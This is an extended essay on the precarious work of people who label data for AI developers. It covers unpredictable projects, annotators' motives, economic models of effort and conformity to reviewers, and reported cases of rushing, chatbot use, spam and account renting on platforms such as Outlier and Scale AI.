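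Even people who get onto a project can't tell how long it will last. Two days after Katya started on her first project, Mercor paused it, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Fowler (2026) counts 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. In an extract in Longreads (2026), she describes how platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026.

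Large and long-running projects also end suddenly. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told the thousands of people on a project called Musen that it was closing because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Dzieza writes that they had expected it to run until the end of the year. A consultant whom Bianet calls Deniz had worked for the Russian company Yandex for two years when he and the other 30 or so people on his team got an email saying the project was over. He had thought his job was secure because the work had been steady and he had a good relationship with his team leaders.

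Platforms often don't know much more than their annotators about what work is coming. People in the industry described the usual sequence to Dzieza. An AI developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a platform for a batch of data. The platform finds chemists, who work until the batch is complete, and then everyone waits while the developer sees how the data affects the model. The developer may order more, ask for something different, want only organic chemists, or switch to another platform. A senior employee at one large data company said that customers keep the platform in the dark, "so we inevitably keep the contributors in the dark".

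Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a Slack exchange from Dzieza's English original. One worker asked how long a batch of tasks would last and another asked whether there would be time to sleep, but neither got an answer.

Mercor replies that this is contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job. It also told Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as possible. This describes the contract fairly, but an annotator who accepts that any project may end without warning still doesn't know how likely that is, and so can't calculate whether the unpaid work is worth doing.

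### What annotators say about their motives

Three studies asked data workers why they took up this kind of work. All of them are small, and they cover quite different people.

Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025, recruiting them through online platforms, WhatsApp and Signal groups, and referrals from other respondents. The main motive they gave was "financial independence". About 71% had two or more jobs, and half received payment only sometimes or infrequently. Mushro concludes that care duties and political instability push women in particular into annotation, but surveyed only annotators and so can't compare these women with those who chose other work.

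The percentages should be read with some caution. No whole number of people out of 30 makes 71%, so some respondents probably skipped the question. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that uses annotators. And "financial independence" could mean the money a respondent earns now or the better living she hopes to earn eventually, so the answer doesn't show whether need or hope motivates her.

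Over eight months of fieldwork between 2024 and 2025, Rahman and Sultana interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh, wrote short biographies of three of them, and observed almost 60 hours of classes at training centres. Fifteen of the 34 did data annotation, often alongside design, writing or web development. In communities with low incomes and little schooling, people saw platform work as a prestigious technology job and a way to move up. Some took dozens of badly paid tasks to become more visible to clients, because the platforms' algorithms penalised people for inactivity or falling ratings.

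This is hope labour in Kuehn and Corrigan's sense, since people accept low pay for a chance of better work. But most of these people used Upwork and Fiverr, where freelancers compete for clients directly. An annotator on Outlier has no profile to improve for clients to see. The researchers also recruited partly through training centres, where they were likely to meet people who already believed the work had a future.

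For *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), three Google researchers interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with 10 managers and 12 engineers, between December 2020 and July 2021. The annotators were full-time employees of annotation firms, and most labelled images for self-driving cars. Many were engineering graduates who saw annotation as a way into advanced AI work. But the annotators had little chance of being promoted or moving into technical jobs, and the average contract lasted only 12 to 18 months.

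The firms paid the Indian graduates salaries, so their position was closer to Neff's venture labour than to hope labour. Their experience suggests that a secure wage doesn't remove the hope of something better, and that this hope can attract people even when very few of them get the better job. The graduates resemble the highly educated people whom platforms now recruit, but this isn't direct evidence about freelancers who compare chatbot answers.

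### Need, flexibility, interest and the lack of other jobs

People may also put up with unpaid hours out of financial need, which comes up often in Dzieza's interviews. After the Musen project, Mercor offered $16 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, but some Californians accepted it because they needed the money.

But need explains why people accept low pay better than why they accept none. An unpaid test doesn't help with this month's rent unless paid work follows, so a person in need must also believe there is some chance that it will. Need lowers the value of the alternatives, as in the last row of the table, and so makes a small chance of paid work worth taking.

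A shortage of other jobs has the same effect. In August 2025, the recruitment site Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each received 26% more applications on average. Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, told Dzieza that 85% of her work had disappeared within a year, which she blamed on generative AI. The only listings that matched her skills were for training it. If she is right, generative AI has reduced what she can earn elsewhere, so she gives up less income by working unpaid for the platforms.

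Flexibility and interest matter more to people who already have an income. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who joined Mercor in the summer of 2025 because she had free time and was curious about AI. She now trains models after work for 20 hours a week and makes as much as she does in 40 hours at her main job. A hospital doctor in San Francisco works about 10 hours for Mercor on her days off. Another extract from Dzieza's feature, in Longreads, mentions a playwright who makes $10,000 a month. Even Katya enjoyed her first project and said it was "like having a real job".

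People like Kozak can treat a failed test as just a wasted evening. For someone who gets most of her income from a platform, flexibility can also mean keeping every evening free in case there is work, which makes it harder to take another job.

Two experiments could tell these motives apart. If a platform announced on Monday that a project would end on Friday with no further work, annotators motivated by interest might still read Thursday's revised guidelines unpaid, while those hoping for more work would have no reason to. A platform could also tell half of its applicants the true pass rate before an unpaid test and see how many of them still took it. No known study has used either method. Platforms have the pass rates and could run the second experiment in a week, but they might lose many applicants.

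## How should the hope of more work affect labels, in theory?

An annotator who hopes for another project has a reason to please the platform that assigns projects. Economic theory suggests this could change her labels in two opposite ways. She may read the answers more carefully, because careless work could lose her the next project. Or she may report the answer she expects a reviewer to prefer, even when she thinks the other one is better. Most of the relevant models describe employees or managers, and the few that describe preference labels rest on simplified assumptions about how annotators behave.

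### What the platform can't see

Moral hazard arises when a buyer cannot see how much effort a worker makes. It is especially hard to manage with preference labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that these labels usually have no correct answer, since two careful people may prefer different responses. The developer can't judge an annotator by the finished model because training mixes her labels with those of many other people and often with AI-generated data.

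Liu and colleagues describe effort with a single number, the commitment rate η (the Greek letter eta). This is the share of items that an annotator judges with care. She labels the rest at random. If careful annotators prefer answer A with probability p, the chance that she chooses A is

η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Suppose 80% of careful annotators would choose A. An annotator who is always careful chooses A 80% of the time, one who is careful half the time chooses it 65% of the time, and one who never reads the answers chooses it 50% of the time. But a platform that sees someone choosing A 65% of the time can't tell whether she is careless or whether the pairs are close enough to divide careful people 65 to 35. If careful people split evenly on a pair, she has a 50% chance of choosing A however often she is careful, so the platform can't detect carelessness from choices on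 that pair.

In the model, poor labels can come from exhaustion or lack of expertise as well as deliberate cheating, although an annotator can't choose to have more expertise. She is equally likely to be careful on every item, and her careless labels are random, like coin tosses. A real annotator probably skims the long technical answers and reads the short ones. If she is tired, she may choose whichever answer is longer, which isn't random.

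*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative in which low effort makes two answers harder to tell apart, instead of making the annotator guess at random some of the time. It multiplies the gap between the answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by her level of effort. With a gap of 1, she picks the better answer 73% of the time at full effort and 62% at half effort in both models. With a gap of 3, full effort gives 95% in both, but half effort gives 82% in the alternative and 73% in the coin-toss model. The alternative seems more realistic for someone who skims, since she will still notice an obviously bad answer.

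### What different kinds of pay reward

In both models, the annotator weighs the value of her pay against the burden of her effort, which grows as she takes more care. If her pay is the same however carefully she works, her best choice is to take no care.

None of the usual ways of paying annotators avoids this. A fixed weekly sum rewards neither speed nor care. Pay per task rewards speed. If a comparison pays $5 and takes 20 minutes to do properly or five to do badly, a careful annotator makes $15 an hour and a careless one $60. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but an annotator can leave the task open for 20 minutes without reading it. Time limits make this harder, but annotators who lose pay for running over have a reason to hurry again.

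The platform could add a bonus for something it can measure, but annotators would then have a reason to neglect everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a model that explains why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Prendergast's (1999) survey of the research describes how paying for only some parts of a job moves effort towards them and away from the rest.

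Suppose an annotator has 30 minutes to compare two answers to a medical question and write a justification. The most useful thing she can do is look up the claims in each answer. If the platform pays a bonus for justifications of at least 150 words with no spelling mistakes, she may spend 20 of those minutes polishing the text instead. The bonus then makes the label worse, even though the platform measured the justification accurately.

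A fixed wage would avoid this, but only if the annotator takes some care without a bonus. In the models of annotation, effort is always unpleasant, so she takes none. Whether fixed pay is a good idea therefore depends partly on why people do the work. Someone who joined out of curiosity may look up the claims anyway, while someone rushing to finish enough tasks to pay the rent may not.

Prendergast's survey predicts that firms will seldom use explicit performance pay for complex jobs, and describes subjective evaluation as a common substitute. On an annotation platform, this evaluation usually comes from a reviewer, and the reward for a good review may just be that the annotator can keep working.

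### Future work as a reason to take care

The prospect of future work can give workers a reason to be careful even if today's pay does not. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) uses this idea to explain why unemployment persists. In its model, workers choose whether to work properly or shirk, and the firm occasionally catches shirkers and fires them. If fired workers could immediately get equally good jobs, they would lose nothing by being fired, and everyone would shirk. Firms therefore try to pay more than the going wage. When they all do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment means that fired workers lose income before they find another job.

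A worker in the model will work properly if

chance of being caught × value of keeping the job ≥ effort saved by shirking

The value of keeping the job is how much better off an annotator is with it than without it. This depends on how many hours of work remain and how much more the work pays than she could earn elsewhere.

Suppose an annotator could save effort she values at $5 by being careless, and the platform has a 10% chance of catching her and removing her from the project. The project pays $25 an hour, and she could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. With 20 hours of work left, removal would cost her $200, so her expected loss from carelessness is $20 and she takes care. With four hours left, removal would cost her $40, so her expected loss is only $4 and she is careless.

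Several other changes lead to the same result. The table keeps the $5 saving and varies the rest.

| Situation | Value of keeping the work | Extra chance of removal if careless | Expected loss | Does care pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours left | $200 | 10% | $20 | Yes |
| 4 hours left | $40 | 10% | $4 | No |
| 20 hours left, but an 80% chance that the client cancels first | $40 | 10% | $4 | No |
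| 20 hours left, but she could earn $23 an hour elsewhere | $40 | 10% | $4 | No |
| 20 hours left, but the platform also removes 8% of careful annotators | $200 | 2% | $4 | No |

The third row shows why workers have less reason to take care on unreliable projects. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a job may end for reasons unrelated to the worker's effort, and the more likely this is, the more the firm has to pay to prevent shirking. In the example, the pay needed to make care worthwhile rises from $17.50 an hour when the project is certain to last 20 hours to $27.50 when it has an 80% chance of being cancelled. A platform that can't promise steady work must therefore pay more or check more often to get the same amount of care.

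The last row has no counterpart in the original model, which assumes that firms never mistake a hard worker for a shirker. That assumption fits annotation badly, because a careful annotator may disagree with a reviewer only because the two answers were close, and platforms can remove people without giving a reason. If annotators believe that removal is mostly luck, the threat of it does little to make them careful.

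Workers in the model also know how likely they are to lose the job and how hard it is to find another, while annotators have to guess. Someone who wrongly expects a project to last for months will take more care than someone who knows it ends on Friday, so a platform might get better labels by keeping the end date vague. False hope would then benefit the platform and harm the annotator, at least until she had seen enough projects close early to stop expecting them to last.

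When many annotators are waiting for work, one who loses a place on a project will find it harder to get another, and so has more reason to work carefully. But if the platform spreads the same number of tasks over three times as many people, each place is worth less, which weakens that incentive. Shapiro and Stiglitz divide workers into those with jobs and those without, but an annotator may have a place on a project and still spend most of the week waiting for tasks.

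The model also assumes that a dismissal carries no stigma, because all workers are identical and the next employer learns nothing from it. Shapiro and Stiglitz recognised that this was unrealistic for many jobs. They expected unemployment to discipline workers most in lower-skilled jobs, where employers look less closely at people's histories. Annotators often have advanced degrees, but confidentiality rules leave them with little history to show a new platform. In this respect, a lawyer who grades chatbot memos may be closer to a casual labourer than to a lawyer in a firm.

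An employer could also ask workers for a deposit and keep it if they shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz doubted this would work, because the employer would be tempted to accuse honest workers of shirking and keep the money. They saw the same problem with low starting pay that rises later, since the employer could fire workers just before the increase. Concern for its reputation can discourage an employer from cheating only if applicants can find out how it treated earlier workers and tell fair dismissals from unfair ones.

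Unpaid training resembles the low starting pay, because the annotator gives up money now and hopes to recover it from later work. Earnings that a platform can withhold when it closes an account are closer to a deposit. Both might encourage careful work, but only among annotators who trust the platform to reward it. Neither the model nor these terms show that platforms remove people to save money.

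### Making a good impression early

Someone may also work hard to convince an employer that she is talented. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), Holmström considers a manager whose output depends on talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows exactly how talented she is, so employers use her past output to set her pay. This gives her a reason to work even without a performance contract. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so she doesn't fool anyone, but if she stopped, she would look less talented than she is.

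The incentive is strongest at the start, when employers know least. If a platform judged annotators by their average rating, each new rating would make up a smaller share of the average, falling from a tenth for the tenth rating to a thousandth for the thousandth. In Holmström's model, effort eventually falls to zero if talent never changes, because employers have nothing left to learn about it. If talent keeps changing, recent work continues to matter and effort settles at a steady level. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

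If this applies to annotators, they should be most careful on their first tasks, and careful again when they start a project in an unfamiliar subject. However, in Holmström's model, employers compete for the manager and can all see her record, so good work raises her wage. An annotator's ratings usually stay with one platform. Good ratings may bring her more tasks without raising her rate, and if the platform doesn't use ratings to hand out work, she has no reason to build up a record.

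Holmström also warned that concern for reputation can distort the risks managers take. It could similarly distort labels, where the risky choice is an answer few other people would pick.

### Agreeing with the reviewer

An annotator can protect her place on a project by giving the answers that her reviewer wants. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that a firm can create this incentive by trying to make people work. The blog Overcoming Bias, in *Why Yes Men*, explains the model simply. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and an employee can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever find out the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate. This encourages honest work, because a careful estimate is more likely to be close, but it also encourages the employee to find out what the boss thinks.

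A preference label usually can't be checked against a true answer later, so a platform that judges annotators by comparing their labels with a reviewer's is in much the same position as the boss. Whether annotators then label dishonestly depends on what they know about the reviewer.

Suppose an annotator is 70% sure that answer A is better. A reviewer will read the answers independently, and he picks the better one 80% of the time. The chance that he will choose A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If she wants to agree with him, she should report A, which is also the answer she believes is better.

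Now suppose she has noticed that this reviewer likes long answers with headings, and B has both. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he will choose B. Each disagreement adds one percentage point to her chance of losing work worth $200, so it costs her $2 on average. Reporting A would therefore cost her $1.60 on average and reporting B would cost her 40 cents, so she reports B. She is still 70% sure that A is better, but her opinion no longer affects the label.

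The gain from conforming is $1.20. If giving a false label bothers her as much as losing 50 cents would, she conforms. If her place were worth only $40, the gain would be 24 cents and she would report A. More valuable future work makes her read more carefully, but it also makes disagreeing with the reviewer more expensive. An unreliable project should therefore produce labels that are more careless but less slanted towards the reviewer.

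This makes agreement rates hard to interpret. An annotator who has learned the reviewer's tastes can agree with him more often than one who reads every word and reports what she thinks. A platform may still take high agreement as proof of care, because careless annotators agree with the reviewer less often than careful ones.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A platform could similarly stop penalising disagreement, but it would lose some of the discipline that reviews provide. The post on Overcoming Bias adds that a boss in this model should hide his own opinion until the last moment and stop employees from comparing estimates, whereas real bosses tend to make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that bosses have bosses too, and look better when their subordinates agree with them. Reviewers on a platform might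 have the same motive if somebody else judges them by how often annotators accept their corrections.

The problem may be worse where the platform can see what annotators do but not the results. The economist Andrea Prat distinguishes information about an agent's action from information about its consequences. He finds that information about the action can encourage conformism, which makes it harder both to discipline agents and to tell good ones from bad. Platforms can record every label and time every task, but they can't trace changes in a chatbot's quality to one annotator's choices.

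However, annotators on many projects don't know who will review their work or what that person likes, and a given label might not be reviewed at all. An annotator's own opinion is then often her best guess at what the reviewer thinks. The incentive to misreport grows as she learns to predict the reviewer, for example from his comments on her earlier work.

Following someone else's judgment can also be sensible. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that an instruction contains information, which a reasonable person can't ignore even when her own evidence points the other way. If the annotator in the first example learned that her reviewer had chosen B, her confidence in A should fall from 70% to about 37%, because he is right more often than she expects to be. She could then honestly report B. If he were right only 60% of the time, she should still be 61% confident in A, and changing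 her label to B would mean hiding her opinion.

Kim and Ryu also describe people who defy instructions in order to show that they are talented enough to know better. Defying instructions seems less useful to an annotator, because a reviewer who marks her label as wrong may never find out that she had a good reason for it.

### Misreporting to gain influence

Annotators might also want to change the model's behaviour. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who gives a response an extreme rating of 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards the score she thinks it deserves. In the paper's theoretical model, several annotators report the probability that one answer is better than another. The system combines their reports, trains the language model and repeats this, perhaps every week. Each annotator wants as much weight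 as possible in the combined result over all the rounds.

Hao and Duan find that a simple average performs badly because it gives the least accurate annotator as much weight as the most accurate one, however many rounds go by. Although the median is a standard way to discourage exaggeration, it fails here because every annotator wants to give the middle report. Their reports converge on a common number that may have nothing to do with what any of them believe.

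Their solution is to wait until customers have used the model and shown which answer they prefer. The system then reduces each annotator's weight according to the square of her error. Suppose an annotator believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.21. Exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. She can therefore expect to keep the most influence by reporting what she believes.

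This works only if the system eventually learns the right answer. Customers' reactions may not reveal that answer when the question is medical or politically disputed. Hao and Duan tested their method with randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so their simulations don't show how people would behave. Their annotators also report probabilities, whereas someone who can only choose A or B has much less room to exaggerate.

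Influence seems an unlikely motive for most freelancers, who often don't know which company's model they are training. Future tasks would be a more plausible reward than a share of the vote. If the platform allocated tasks based on customers' later reactions, an annotator who wanted more work would have a reason to be honest. But if it used a reviewer's opinion, she would have a reason to give the answer she expected the reviewer to favor, as in Prendergast's model.

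*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Duan, 2026) considers workers who may misreport for payment as well as influence. According to the paper, most existing methods for combining feedback over time assume honest workers, and research on paying for honesty has mostly looked at feedback collected once. That research leaves out the weeks or months over which an annotator might try to earn her next project.

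### When agreement is what the buyer wants

An annotator who conforms to a reviewer may still be labelling correctly. In Coyne's extension account, the annotator's job is to apply the designers' views. If the developer wants short answers, an annotator who prefers long ones should set her preference aside, and a reviewer who corrects her is doing what the developer wants. Conforming makes the label wrong only if the reviewer has misunderstood the guidelines. An annotator who wants to keep her job may then repeat the reviewer's mistake even if she has understood the guidelines herself.

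If the developer wants evidence of what people think, conformity does more damage. Suppose three annotators each believe that most users would prefer A, but all report B because they know their reviewer likes it. The data then show a unanimous vote for B that reflects only the reviewer's taste. Even if B is the more popular answer, the three copied votes make the developer more confident than it should be. Conformity can also hide factual errors. If a doctor notices that the reviewer's favourite answer gives the wrong dose, her disagreement is the most useful thing she can contribute.

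Conformity also defeats the purpose of consulting annotators under Coyne's authority account, in which they represent the public and have a right to decide. They can't exercise that right if they lose work for disagreeing with the company that hired them.

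## What do annotators do to keep their work?

Journalists, researchers and unions have found some annotators reading answers carefully and leaning towards whatever a reviewer likes, as theory would predict for people who want more work. They have also found annotators rushing, pasting in text from chatbots, working under other people's names and keeping quiet about problems. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, leaked documents and undercover tests, which show that people do these things but seldom how many do.

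### Rushing

Raters of Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, complained early on about time limits. In July 2023, Davey Alba of Bloomberg reported that these raters, who worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, had instructions that allowed as little as three minutes for some answers. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, had warned the US Congress in a letter that May that this pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He was speaking from experience, but nobody had compared three-minute ratings with slower ones.

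*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an article by Varsha Bansal about people who rated Google's AI products for another firm, GlobalLogic. One rater's time limit had shrunk from 30 minutes per task to 15, to read, check and rate about 500 words per answer. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer in North Carolina, was first told that quality mattered more than speed. Within days, managers were asking why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to get her numbers up and not to worry about what she was producing.

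Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, hurried ratings could mislead Google about how well its systems work without training its models to perform worse.

GlobalLogic's raters, who were paid by the hour, hurried to protect their jobs. Freelancers on Outlier can also lose pay on a task if they work too slowly. According to Ciraolo, workers in DiPLab's study of 35 Europeans said they usually had about 20 minutes to finish a task and got half the pay if they took longer.

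Annotators also rush because they compete for tasks. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several people see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. Clara (not her real name), a former worker, said she finished each task as fast as she could and immediately started the next, because otherwise others would take it.

Some bonuses rewarded speed. Thomas Le Bonniec, who led the DiPLab study, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times. A worker who didn't sleep would have just over seven minutes for each task, and one who slept for eight hours would have less than five, so the offer presumably applied to tasks much shorter than 20 minutes.

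Spread over 200 tasks, the $100 to $200 bonus adds only 50 cents to a dollar per task. But if workers get it only by finishing all 200, someone who has done 180 with an hour left would gain $5 to $10 for each of the last 20, on top of the normal pay. She would have a strong reason to click through them without reading.

In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the communications specialist called Victoria also describes a client that sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when people ran over. Her account and Clara's explain why people hurry, but neither includes a count of mistakes.

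### Learning what reviewers accept

According to Bansal's article, two GlobalLogic raters who disagreed about an answer would meet to settle on a rating. One worker said the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing theirs. Casilli, a sociologist who studies the people behind AI systems, told Bansal that participants with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway such decisions. After the meeting, the two ratings match, so anyone who sees only the final data can't tell that the raters disagreed.

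*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) found similar pressure from superiors and clients in image labelling. For the study, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed and interviewed workers at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Annotators who were unsure how to label a picture usually asked a superior, who tried to work out what the client wanted. The annotators' own interpretations mattered much less than the client's categories. On Coyne's extension account, annotation should work this way.

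There is much less evidence about freelancers who compare chatbot answers, but Scale AI marked these contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" in spreadsheets that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers the June 2025 Business Insider investigation that found them. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

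Annotators who know that a reviewer may put them in one of these groups have a reason to learn his standards. The spreadsheets don't show whether anyone changed a label as a result. A researcher could find out by asking annotators for a confidential opinion before they submit each label, then comparing that opinion with the label. No known study has done this with freelancers who give feedback to chatbots.

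### Using chatbots to do the work

An annotator short of time can ask a chatbot to write her justification or choose the better answer. Platforms commonly forbid this because a developer that pays for human judgement doesn't want another model's opinion.

The only measurements of how many workers use chatbots to do their tasks come from other kinds of online work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to shorten summaries of medical research. They recorded keystrokes, which reveal pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise a chatbot's writing. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

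In a follow-up by the same group on Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, the figure was around 30% when the instructions didn't mention chatbots. Asking people not to use them and making it harder, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut chatbot use by about half. In another Prolific survey, published by Zhang, Xu and Alvero in 2025, 34% of participants admitted to using a language model to help with open-ended questions.

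These figures concern writing tasks and come from a period when chatbots were much weaker than in 2026. An annotator who compares two answers may submit only a click. If she shows both answers to a chatbot on her phone and copies its choice, the platform has no pasted text to detect. The rate for preference labels could therefore be lower or much higher than a third.

An annotator can use a chatbot without letting it replace her judgement, for example by choosing an answer herself and then asking the chatbot to fix the grammar of her explanation. If she lets the chatbot choose, she passes on its preferences and mistakes. If her colleagues let the same chatbot choose, their labels will also agree with hers, and a platform could take that agreement as a sign of quality.

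### The spam on Scale AI's work for Google

In 2025, Inc. magazine published the most detailed account of bad work by freelance annotators. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts the investigation, which drew on internal Scale AI documents and interviews with former contractors. It examined Bulba Experts, a programme in which subject experts were supposed to help train Google's AI systems.

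Between March 2023 and April 2024, independent contractors working through Remotasks and Outlier submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam to the programme, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that Scale paid many of the spammers anyway, because it was almost impossible to catch everyone. One former contributor told Inc. that people "made so much money". Some of those Scale did catch returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

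A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients asked for people with particular degrees, but contributors got in without anyone verifying their degrees or doing background checks. The manager also recalled that the team responsible for assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single team, where they spammed every task.

Scale tried to stop them with fairly crude measures. In memos, it told staff to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

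Both measures could hurt honest workers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. The study doesn't establish how often ZeroGPT made this mistake on Scale's tasks, but many of the people working on them were not native speakers. Scale also removed Kenyan annotators because of their country, regardless of how well they had worked.

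A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained "so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track". The company said the documents show it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers. It could still have received a lot of spam. Landymore wonders how much of it ended up in Google's models, but the evidence he describes isn't enough to tell.

The case fits the theory of moral hazard, since removal does little to deter someone who can come back with a VPN. Suppose a task pays $10 and takes half an hour to do well or two minutes to fill with nonsense. An honest worker earns $20 an hour. If reviewers reject one bad task in five, a spammer who can always return earns $240 an hour. Even if they reject nine in ten, the spammer earns $30 an hour.

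Poor screening would produce some of the same spam even if annotators were honest. A person with no training in chemistry may write false statements about it while trying hard, or may turn to a chatbot because she can't do the task alone. Better incentives would not give her the missing knowledge. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli accuses Scale of hiring en masse without proper vetting and of deliberately mismatching workers with tasks to justify low pay. The former manager's account supports the first accusation, but the second would need evidence of what Scale's managers intended.

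To separate the two causes, Scale would have needed to check some contributors' qualifications while leaving their pay and supervision unchanged. If spam had persisted among the qualified contributors, incentives would have been the likelier explanation. The published accounts don't include such a comparison or the share of all work that was spam.

We also can't learn much about hope labour from this case. The people who made money quickly from gibberish don't seem to have been protecting a long relationship with the platform, unlike an annotator who has spent weeks trying to get onto a project and expects to stay.

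### Renting and buying accounts

Some people keep working by using an account in someone else's name. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to a person in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* draws on undercover reporting in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. The groups also offered accounts on other platforms, including Prolific.

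In the first test, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Felix, asked for his personal details to open an Outlier account. Felix used a residential proxy, a service that makes a connection appear to come from an ordinary home, because Outlier checks for commercial VPNs. A text message arrived on the Spanish phone, and Outlier asked Bartolome to upload his identity card. The reporter stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether the account would have passed the last check. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work.

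Bartolome then tried to buy an account from someone called Rehan, who advertised one that paid $35 an hour for $70. After Bartolome paid, Rehan asked for $30 more, and then another $50. Bartolome refused the last payment and never got an account. Some of the sellers in this market are evidently scamming people who want the work, so sellers' claims about their success deserve some suspicion.

In another test, the reporters advertised for "taskers" to do the work on a Romanian's account for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans responded. One, called Victor, said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%. Another sent screenshots of projects he had apparently done on an Italian account.

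A worker who gets 40% of the pay from someone else's $35-an-hour account earns $14 an hour, while the owner takes $21 without doing any of the work. The worker's share is still more than the $12.50 maximum that Outlier advertises for work in Swahili in Tanzania. Many Kenyans also lost the legal route to this work when Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024.

Someone using a rented account can still produce good labels. Victor said the way to avoid suspension was to submit good work, and he may have known more mathematics than the named account holder. But the developer would be wrong about who made the judgement. If it wanted a Canadian's opinion of a joke or an insult, Victor's label would be poor evidence, however carefully he read the answers.

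The trade also makes removal less frightening for anyone who can get another account. Outlier seems to have responded by banning more accounts. A man who said he ran a team of taskers complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier was banning many more people. The company did not say whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the tasks. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts promptly.

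### Admitting doubt and reporting faults

A developer also needs to know when an annotator is unsure, when an instruction makes no sense and how long the work really takes. Annotators can report this only if the task allows it and they don't expect to lose work for doing so.

Some tasks do let annotators express doubt. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), the paper describing Meta's model, explains that annotators had to choose one of two answers but could record that it was only "negligibly better" or that they were unsure. Meta used these grades in training, so that a clear preference had a stronger effect on the reward model than a marginal one.

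Skipping a task is another way to admit ignorance. In December 2024 Charles Rollet of TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for GlobalLogic's raters. They had been allowed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, but the new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip prompts that were incomplete or contained harmful material requiring special consent. The note let raters be honest, but it would protect the data only if somebody read it before using the rating. One of Jackson-Artis's tasks was to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject in which she had no expertise.

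Annotators can report faulty instructions freely when someone is there to answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, and its researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. In an anonymous survey, the 19 contractors who replied generally said they enjoyed the work, considered the pay fair, and appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. OpenAI ran the survey itself, and fewer than half of the contractors took part. Still, these contractors had direct contact with the people who would use their labels, which is rare on projects with thousands of workers and a secret client.

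An annotator can lose money by recording her true hours. Hourly pay gives her a reason to overstate them, while a time limit gives her a reason to understate them by reading the instructions before she starts the timer. If she spends 28 minutes on a task but records only 20, the platform might conclude that its limit is reasonable, or even lower it. This is an inference from how the limits work, as nobody has published a comparison of recorded and actual hours on these tasks.

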